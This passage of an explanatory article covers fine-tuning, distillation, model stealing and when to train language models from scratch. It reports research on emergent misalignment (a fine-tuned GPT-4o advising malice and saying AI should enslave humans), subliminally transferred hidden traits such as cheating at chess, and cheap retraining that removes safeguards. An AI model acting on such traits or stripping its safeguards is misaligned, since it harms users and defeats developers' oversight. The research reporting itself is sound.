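The most familiar problem is forgetting. Training only on Portuguese text doesn't penalize a model for getting worse at English, so updates that improve its Portuguese are made even if they harm its English. Tests of the old abilities reveal the damage. When Glocker and colleagues adapted their models, they mixed some English and code into the training data for every language except the three with the least text. They also cite a finding that including English text helps preserve abilities in the new language. Outsiders who lack the original training data have to mix in similar data instead.

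Loss of plasticity is a different fault, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training one network on 2,000 image tasks in succession, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy on a new task fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the last task, about the same as for a network with no hidden layers. Regularly resetting a few little-used neurons to random weights prevented the decline. It isn't clear how much this matters for a language model that goes through only three or four further stages of training.

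A long pretraining run can also make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared two checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. After identical instruction training, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They think longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, since adding random noise to the weights also did more harm after longer pretraining. A developer can detect the problem only by fine-tuning several checkpoints, which an outsider with just the final weights can't do. Still, heavily trained models can be good starting points. Corrêa and colleagues improved the Qwen3 models, which had been trained on more than 30 trillion tokens.

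### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Further training can also cause failures that the training task gives no sign of. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans when asked about things unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions chosen to bring them out, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

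In a control experiment, the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security. Training on the same code then produced no such effect, so the model in the main experiment seems to have learned something about the intention behind the answers as well as the flaws. Gradient descent raises the probability of the training answers by whatever change is easiest, and making the model generally more malicious may be easier than teaching it one specific habit.

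Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders to identify features for certain kinds of character, including a "toxic persona" that became more active after the harmful training. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. But developers have to notice the fault before they can repair it, and a company that fine-tunes a model on its own code and tests only the code might not.

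The effects of training don't always spread this far. Marosi and Antal taught one of their chess models to answer checks by a knight, which no piece can block. The probability it assigned to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 per cent for knight checks, but fell from 39 to 35 per cent in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Nobody can yet reliably predict which lessons a model will generalize.

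### What the new owner inherits

Some features of a model, such as its tokenizer, don't change however long its weights are trained. Qwen3's tokenizer has about 151,000 tokens, many of which are useless for Portuguese but still take up memory. Corrêa and colleagues replaced the entire tokenizer with one of 49,000 tokens, although Debian's rationale listed the tokenizer among the things a person with only the weights cannot change.

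They did this without training at first. The method uses a second model that already has the new tokenizer. For each new token, a program finds a few tokens shared by both models whose rows of numbers in the second model add up, in certain proportions, to the new token's row. It then combines Qwen's own rows for the shared tokens in the same proportions. The models kept much of their performance on the hard tests but got worse at the easy ones, which depend more on fluent Portuguese, until continued pretraining repaired the damage.

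Developers can also add parts to an architecture. Cursor added layers to Kimi K2.5 that predict several tokens ahead, so the model runs faster. It is much harder to replace a part that the rest of the model has adapted to, such as the attention mechanism. The more of the old design a developer replaces, the less useful the old weights are.

### Can a developer prevent further training?

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, including to remove its safeguards. Some researchers have tried to make weights that resist this, with limited success so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more. When other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer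 tend to make the model worse in general.

Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data works better, at least for whole fields of science or engineering, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. Even so, filtering only delays a capability, according to experiments by Marosi and Antal, and the amount of data needed to restore it falls as the model gets better at everything else. They found this in chess and in ordinary web text, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen very little of the programming language Rust learned it in the same way. Casper and colleagues think that safeguards can at best make harmful retraining more laborious. They doubt that even a model that resisted thousands of training steps would be much harder to misuse, since that much training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

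## Copying a model by training another on its outputs

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so unlike further training, it doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different architecture. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

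Distillation copies the teacher's behavior without explaining how the teacher produces it. The student's weights are as hard to interpret as the teacher's and may carry out a different algorithm, just as the Clock and Pizza networks gave the same answers by different methods.

### Probabilities and text

In pretraining, the model learns from the token that actually came next in the text. In the original form of distillation, it learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token that could have come next. If the teacher gives token w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), the loss at one position is

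L = −Σ p(w) log q(w), summed over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

This is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Someone who has only the text that the teacher wrote must use a weaker version,

L = −log q(w*),

where w* is the token the teacher happened to pick.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". With either loss, a training step raises or lowers each word's score in proportion to the gap between the word's target probability and the probability the student gives it.

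| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the probabilities | Push if the teacher wrote "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| mug | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| moon | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

From the text alone, the student learns that "mug" is as wrong as "moon", while the probabilities show it that people often pour tea into mugs and hardly ever into moons. If the teacher completed the same sentence many times, training on its text would have the same average effect as training on its probabilities. But training data seldom repeat a sentence that often, and even in 100 completions "moon" has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing.

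Anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate the probability it gives each possible next token, though these probabilities are easiest to use if the student has the same tokenizer. Customers of a commercial model usually get only text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, notes that "distillation" now mostly means training on a stronger model's text, although the word comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on training a student to match a teacher's probabilities.

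### When a student beats a model trained directly

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how well distillation works as a replacement for ordinary pretraining. Most of them work at Apple. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, using up to 512 billion tokens, and the students learned only from the teachers' full probabilities. The researchers then fitted a formula for the student's loss:

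L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens the student learns from. L̃ is the loss the same student would reach if trained directly on D tokens. The other letters are constants. The teacher's size and training data affect the result only through L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one with the same loss.

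The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more text, so a very capable student ends up about as good as its teacher. The formula predicts the measured losses to within about 1 per cent. It can't be exactly right, because with positive constants it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, and in some experiments the student did better than the teacher.

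Even if the teacher's compute is not counted, distillation gives a student a lower loss than direct training only when the amount of text is modest. With enough text, direct training catches up and usually does better, because a directly trained student is then limited only by its size, while a distilled student generally also learns the teacher's errors. Larger students need more text before direct training catches up.

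The teacher usually does cost something. By the approximation behind the 6ND formula, the total is

C ≈ 6ND + 2N_T D + 6N_T D_T,

where N_T is the teacher's parameter count and D_T the number of tokens it trained on. The middle term is the cost of running the teacher over the student's text. (Busbridge and colleagues use a slightly more exact count.) Take a student with 1 billion parameters that learns from 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion parameters that trained on 140 billion.

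| Costs included | FLOP | Tokens of direct training for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 100 billion |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 333 billion |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 1.3 trillion |
| All three, with ten students sharing the teacher's costs | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 220 billion |

A developer that trains this teacher for a single student could instead train the student on 13 times as much text. The fitted formula predicts that direct training always gives a lower loss when the budget includes training the teacher for one student. The result can change if the developer already has the teacher, wants to sell it as a product anyway, or distills it into a family of models. The last row assumes that the ten students learn from the same text, so the developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them.

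Someone who downloads an open-weight model to use as a teacher doesn't pay for its training, but does pay to run it. In this example, running the teacher costs more than twice as much as training the student.

These results may help explain why developers disagree about distillation. Busbridge and colleagues cite several families of models, including Google's Gemma, that improved when developers used distillation in pretraining, and one study in which it made models worse. But the experiments measured prediction error on web text, so they don't show how well a student learns to reason or write code from a teacher's answers.

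### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the student's loss is the sum of L_T and g, and g rises as L_T falls. With made-up numbers, a teacher with a loss of 2.8 might leave the student 0.3 behind, at 3.1. A better teacher, at 2.5, might leave it 0.5 behind, at 3.0. A still better one, at 2.2, might leave it 0.9 behind, at 3.1 again.

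Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the better the teacher was, the further the student's probabilities were from the teacher's. A strong teacher probably bases its predictions on distinctions that a weak student can't make, so the student is trained to match predictions it can't reproduce.

In the formula, the gap depends on L_T divided by L̃, not on size alone. This ratio compares how well the teacher has learned with how well the student could learn by itself. A student that will see more text can therefore use a better teacher, even if the student's size stays the same. When the developer also has to pay for the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, because running a large one over all the text is too expensive.

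### What outputs reveal about the weights

Someone who can see only a model's outputs can also try to recover its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for the last layer of some commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A model computes the scores for its whole vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 numbers, by multiplying its last matrix by a list whose length is the model's width. All the score lists it can produce therefore lie in a space with that many dimensions. Once someone has collected more score lists than the width, each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so they can find the width by counting the independent lists.

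The researchers spent less than $20 to find that OpenAI's ada and babbage models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide and to recover their last matrices. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last matrix would cost less than $2,000. They also tested the method on six open models, where they could check the answer, and five of the widths they found were off by at most one. For the sixth model, the smallest GPT-2, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

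The recovered matrix differs from the original by an unknown linear transformation, and the researchers prove that nobody can fully resolve this ambiguity from a transformer's outputs. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the method harder or more expensive to use.

All the other layers remained unknown. Carlini and colleagues explain that older methods could recover whole networks from their outputs only when the networks were small and simple, and that these methods don't extend to commercial language models. Someone who wants what those layers contain has to copy the model's behaviour instead.

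### Style without ability

Copying a model's behaviour from its text can seem to work better than it does. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

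But in tests of ability, training on the broad mixture of conversations didn't improve the models' factual knowledge, programming or general exam scores, and sometimes made them worse. When the researchers asked about a technique in reinforcement learning, ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The imitation model's answer had the same layout and confident tone but was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the errors.

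Imitating a narrow task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 factual questions and answers resembling those in a standard test. Models trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Using a larger base model helped more than adding conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should build better base models instead of imitating commercial ones. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the base models had, and the imitation data, roughly a thousandth the size of a pretraining set, could hardly make up the difference.

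Reasoning models have since weakened this conclusion. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on R1's written reasoning and reported large gains in mathematics and programming. A written solution to a competition problem can give the student model thousands of tokens to learn from, compared with only a few in the final answer, and shows it which step to take next. The base models are also much better than those of 2023. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog essay otherwise sceptical about distillation, calls data from the best models a fantastic and fairly efficient way to start training a model to reason.

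This is consistent with the 2023 experiments. Mathematics and programming are limited fields that a developer can cover thoroughly with examples, much like the factual questions in the narrow test. A student can learn a way of working from such examples if its base model already knows the facts it needs. There is less reason to think that a few hundred thousand solutions would teach it a whole science.

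The teacher can also be an open-weight model. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and may even be easier to distill than commercial ones because people can modify them. With the weights, the student's developer can also see the teacher's full output probabilities.

### How much do rivals owe to distillation?

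In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms of service by using Claude to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic concluded that the rapid progress of such companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

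In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to senators. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that the alleged extraction involved 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the letter says the abilities Alibaba sought included reasoning, software engineering and long tasks.

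The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses these four companies, as well as StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation and calls it "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy.

Alibaba didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a separate accusation, that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, released in July. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. According to CSET's summary, the ministry flatly denied the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States. Distillation is widespread in both countries,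 but that doesn't address whether Moonshot had permission.

Commentators outside the companies disagree about how much distillation matters. Just Security, a journal on law and policy, considers it clear that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* calls distillation useful but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback for some companies, and would hurt independent ones more than large technology groups with plenty of their own data.

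The exchanges contain little text compared with a pretraining set. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of a pretraining run on 15 trillion. Alibaba's exchanges would come to 0.4 per cent of such a run, and DeepSeek's to 0.002 per cent. The companies can't have used Claude's answers as a substitute for pretraining.

Post-training uses far less data, so the same exchanges could have made a real difference there. Thirty-two billion tokens is more than 200 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. Some of the exchanges may also have been more useful than their length suggests. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and even a one-token grade can be useful.

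The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Buying the data would add little to the figure, since 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. The objection is stronger if the true cost includes what American companies spent developing the teacher models.

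The evidence so far shows more clearly that the companies used Claude than how much they gained from it. Anthropic competes with them and supports export controls on chips, so it benefits from a high estimate, while the accused companies benefit from a low one. The best test would be to repeat the post-training of one of these models without the disputed data and compare the results, but only the accused companies can do that properly. Until one of them does, the small share of tokens and the availability of open teachers suggest that distillation more likely saved them time than produced most of their progress.

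### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. The researcher instructs a model to love cats and has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program removes every answer that contains anything other than numbers. The researcher then trains a second copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. After training, this copy names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

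Passing on a preference this way generally seems to require that teacher and student come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for cats, dogs and tigers with an OLMo teacher and a Qwen student. The student named cats 2.0 per cent of the time before training and 1.2 per cent after.

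A likely explanation is that the teacher's love of cats slightly changes its activations, which also changes the numbers it tends to output. For a student with the same original weights, the easiest way to reproduce those tendencies may be to make the same change to its activations. In a different model, the same numbers correspond to some other change. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that a trait passed to the student only if adding a direction to the activations could also produce it.

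The effect is real but easily lost. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding in a Qwen model, though some of the numbers differed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the settings of LoRA. A love of cats transferred best with matrices of rank 8 and a love of eagles with rank 64, and neither transferred when all the weights were trainable. The prompt also mattered. At rank 32, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9 per cent under an empty one. Before training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

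More worryingly, the hidden trait can be more complicated than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on ordinary answers, lists of words or numbers from teachers with such traits, after filtering out anything related to the trait.

| Trait | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | 23.5% | 0.0% with a male name |
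| Trying to cheat in a chess game it can't win fairly | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The researchers also trained a student on the original model's answers to the same prompts, to check whether any training on ordinary answers improves counting. That student stayed at about 27 per cent.

Researchers also transferred a skill that the student couldn't have had before. They used 50,000 examples to train a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, then trained a student on unrelated text that the teacher generated. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variance in the small network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. The skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its top 32 tokens. A student trained on the same text without those probabilities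 explained none of the variance.

All of these students were trained with LoRA, so the experiments don't refute the finding that the effect disappears when all the weights can change. The experiments also used the same base model for teacher and student. A company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers therefore has little reason to expect hidden traits to transfer, though the student can still learn faults that are visible in the text. The risk is greater for a developer that uses one version of its model to write training data for another. That developer can't rely on filtering the text and would have to test the student for the teacher's known faults.

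## When training from scratch is the cheaper choice

Fine-tuning, continued pretraining and distillation save money by using an already trained model. The saving is usually large, but it shrinks if the new owner has a lot of new text, if cheaper training methods have appeared since, or if the old weights don't fit the new design.

### What each route costs

| | Improving an existing model | Training a new one |
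|---|---|---|
| Materials | A licence or purchase, often free | Collecting and cleaning the data |
| Finding out what works | Trial runs on the finished weights | Experiments with data, architecture and settings |
| Main training run | 6N FLOP for each token of new text | 6N FLOP for each token of all the text |
| Inherited problems | An unsuitable tokenizer, unknown faults, forgetting | None, though the model will have faults of its own |
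| Use | 2N FLOP per token, with N already fixed | 2N FLOP per token, with N free to suit the job |

The routes are easier to compare in dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per hour

The cost estimates are based on an Nvidia H800 processor with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and on the assumptions that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that speed and that the processor costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 per cent of peak speed and $2 an hour, 10²¹ operations cost about $2,250. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens then costs about $190,000, and fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens costs about $1.

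Adaptation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, Nvidia used about 140,000 processor-hours to teach its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model to reason, which would cost about $280,000 at $2 an hour. But training a new 253-billion-parameter model, the same size as Nvidia's, on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $51 million.

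Running costs can favour a new model. If a new model with 3 billion parameters could do a company's one task as well as an adapted model with 7 billion, it would save 8 × 10⁹ FLOP on every token. Training it on 2 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, so the savings would match the compute used in its final training run after 4.5 trillion tokens of use. The company would recover the money spent on that run somewhat sooner, because processors generate text less efficiently than they train. Few companies process that much text, though, and distilling the larger model may be a cheaper way to get the small one.

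The original training is a sunk cost for anyone whose decision can't change it. Meta has already paid for Llama 3, so a person who downloads it should count that training as zero. A developer that has yet to train its base model should count the whole cost, unless it would train the model anyway for some other purpose. (This is why enlarging a small GPT-2 model saved so much for someone who already had one and so little for someone who didn't.)

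### When a new model overtakes an adapted one

Even when a trained model's weights are free, training from scratch can give a better model for the same compute. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured when this happens for languages. They trained base models on web text in 420 languages. English made up 5 per cent of the text and most other major languages 1.4 per cent each. For each of eight languages, they compared two models with 2 billion parameters. One started from the base model and continued training on text in that language alone, and the other started from random weights.

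The adapted model was better at first. The new one overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. By the 6ND formula, the range is

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (144 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

to 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $3,900 to $7,600 at the prices above.

The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the base model. According to the paper's appendix, that training used 1 trillion tokens (the main text has 1 billion, presumably a slip), or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The new models therefore outperformed models built on the base model, which had received several times as much compute in total. This is less surprising given that 1.4 per cent of a trillion tokens is only 14 billion, so the base model had been trained on fairly little text in each language. However, the new model caught up fastest in English, even though the base model had been trained on more English than any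 other language. Longpre and colleagues say they have no clear hypothesis for the differences between languages.

They also fitted a formula for the compute at which the new model overtakes the adapted one:

C = 1,113,708 × N^1.65

Dividing by 6N turns this into tokens.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 94 billion |
| 2 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 206 billion |
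| 8 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 508 billion |
| 70 billion | 8.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 trillion |

The largest models in the experiments had about 8 billion parameters, so the last row is an extrapolation. A figure caption in the paper gives a constant about nine times larger, but that value would put the crossover for a 2-billion-parameter model at 1.9 trillion tokens, far outside the measured range.

The formula shouldn't be used when the base model is much better than the one in *ATLAS*. Corrêa and colleagues trained their new Portuguese model on over four times as many tokens as the table lists for its size, but it still scored far below their adapted Qwen model on the hard tests. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on over 30 times as much text as the *ATLAS* base model received. Tests of reasoning also measure something different from prediction error. Longpre and colleagues warn that the crossover depends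 on what the base model learned from and for how long.

Many languages also have too little text to reach the crossover. Glocker and colleagues counted Swedish among the languages with plenty of text, and they had 64 billion tokens of it. A developer can train on the same text repeatedly, but the formula doesn't account for repetition, and Longpre and colleagues found diminishing returns from heavy repetition in Hindi and Swahili.

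### Why a head start can end worse

One possible reason for the crossover is that the starting weights affect where training ends up. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams trained one network on a random half of a training set and then on the whole set, and trained another from scratch on the whole set. The network trained from scratch did better on unseen examples, although both had trained on all the data by the end.

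The same procedure did no significant harm to logistic regression, a much simpler classifier. The error of logistic regression has a single lowest point, which training moves toward from any start. A neural network's error has many low points that fit the training data about equally well but perform differently on new data, and early training on part of the data may lead the network to a worse one.

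The penalty was larger when the first round used a smaller share of the data. This suggests that a base model trained on a very large and varied dataset should have a smaller penalty, though these experiments are too small to estimate the size of the effect in a language model. Careful training may also avoid the penalty, since Ibrahim and colleagues' method of continued pretraining matched full retraining. It is unknown whether a similar method would have delayed the crossover in *ATLAS*.

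The tokenizer may be another reason to train from scratch. Longpre and colleagues found that a multilingual tokenizer makes training in a single language less efficient, most of all in English. A developer training a new model can build a tokenizer for the language they want.

### How quickly weights lose value

What a model cost to train is a poor guide to what its weights are worth now. A better guide is the cost of training an equally capable model today, which falls as developers find better methods and data. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, replacing a model that cost K to train costs

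K / gᵗ

after t years. Published estimates of g differ a great deal.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compares 231 models. Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the result. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. Ho and colleagues' later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a factor of 6 a year with its main method, which combines many tests of ability.

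The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), with a median of 16× per year and a weighted average of about 60×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates, and its author guesses 10× per year.

| Basis of the estimate | g | Stated range | Cost of matching a $100 million run two years later |
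|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | $11 million |
| Many tests combined | 6 | 2 to 50 | $2.8 million |
| Reviewer's guess, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 | $1 million |
| Cheapest models at each level of ability, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | $0.4 million |

The ranges are so wide that their middle values are not very reliable. If g is between 2 and 50, matching the $100 million run after two years could cost anywhere from $25 million down to $40,000. Even if g is only 2, the model has lost three quarters of its replacement value by then.

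Some sources give a narrower range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Epoch AI's early figure with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of running open models. These figures are similar, but they don't all measure the same thing, since a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

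### The dispute over the higher estimates

For each level of ability on an index of benchmarks, MIRI finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before. A line fitted through those models gives the yearly decline in the compute needed to reach that level. Each line has only two to eight models on it, and the estimates for individual levels range from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 30,000 a year.

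In the comments on the full post, a reader argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 caused the high results, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author repeated the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the reader accepted that the claim was wrong.

The reader's other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the cost from training the model to running it. A model that needs a tenth of the training compute but writes twenty times as many tokens per answer isn't obviously cheaper. Still, the reader forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the index would fall about 13-fold in a year, close to MIRI's median.

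Epoch AI's early estimate covers only pretraining, but much recent progress has come from post-training. The 2025 estimate falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

For someone who holds old weights, the relevant rate is how fast others can catch up with them, which MIRI tries to measure. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a stronger model can write training data for a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. So the higher estimates of this rate are probably closer to the truth for old weights, provided that the newcomer can use a good teacher.

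For a more concrete check on how fast training is becoming more efficient, Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models. The small open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

### Who gets the lower price

A newcomer gets these savings only by using the newer methods and data, and some of the savings may be available only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations in small training runs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They estimate that the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. They attribute most of the rest to a better balance between model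 size and the amount of training text.

Both changes matter more in large runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over ten years could be only about 20-fold, less than the estimated 32-fold improvement from hardware. These numbers are shaky because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the conclusions about large models require extrapolating to about 10²³. But if they are roughly right, small models lose value more slowly than large ones. The switch to transformers has also already happened, so another big drop in the value of a transformer's weights would have to come from a comparable invention or from better data.

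Epoch AI thinks that better data explains much of the recent progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the differences in architecture look far too small to explain that gain. An outsider without the better data might therefore have to pay much more than the table suggests to match an old model.

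Cheaper hardware lowers the price for everybody. A 32-fold improvement over ten years means doubling every two years, which would cut the table's $11 million to about $5.6 million after two years.

### The experiments before the final run

All the costs so far are for one successful run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on training and research compute in 2024 went on other work. According to press accounts of documents for investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute after spreading the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which makes $2 billion of research compute for the year and $5 billion in total. It estimated that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $0.5 billion, or roughly 10 per cent of that total.

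The exact share is uncertain, but the conclusion seems to hold. The share would be about 12 per cent if OpenAI had spread its research compute over one year, and about 8 per cent over three. The cost of GPT-4.5 is more uncertain. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 processors running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the lowest values gives $130 million, and multiplying the highest gives $1.2 billion, which would still be less than a quarter of the total.

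The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 22.6 per cent of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. For each dollar spent on a final run, the three companies therefore spent another $3.40 to $9.40 on experiments, synthetic data, abandoned models and other research. Some of that spending was for later or unrelated products, so it should not all be counted as the cost of one model. A small team that follows a published recipe would need far fewer experiments.

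A model's final training run can shrink while the total compute used to develop it grows. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Someone who has a model's weights but not its training recipe can still adapt the model, because further training starts from the weights. But they lack most of the lessons from the experiments that led to the final run, and they would need those to train a successor.

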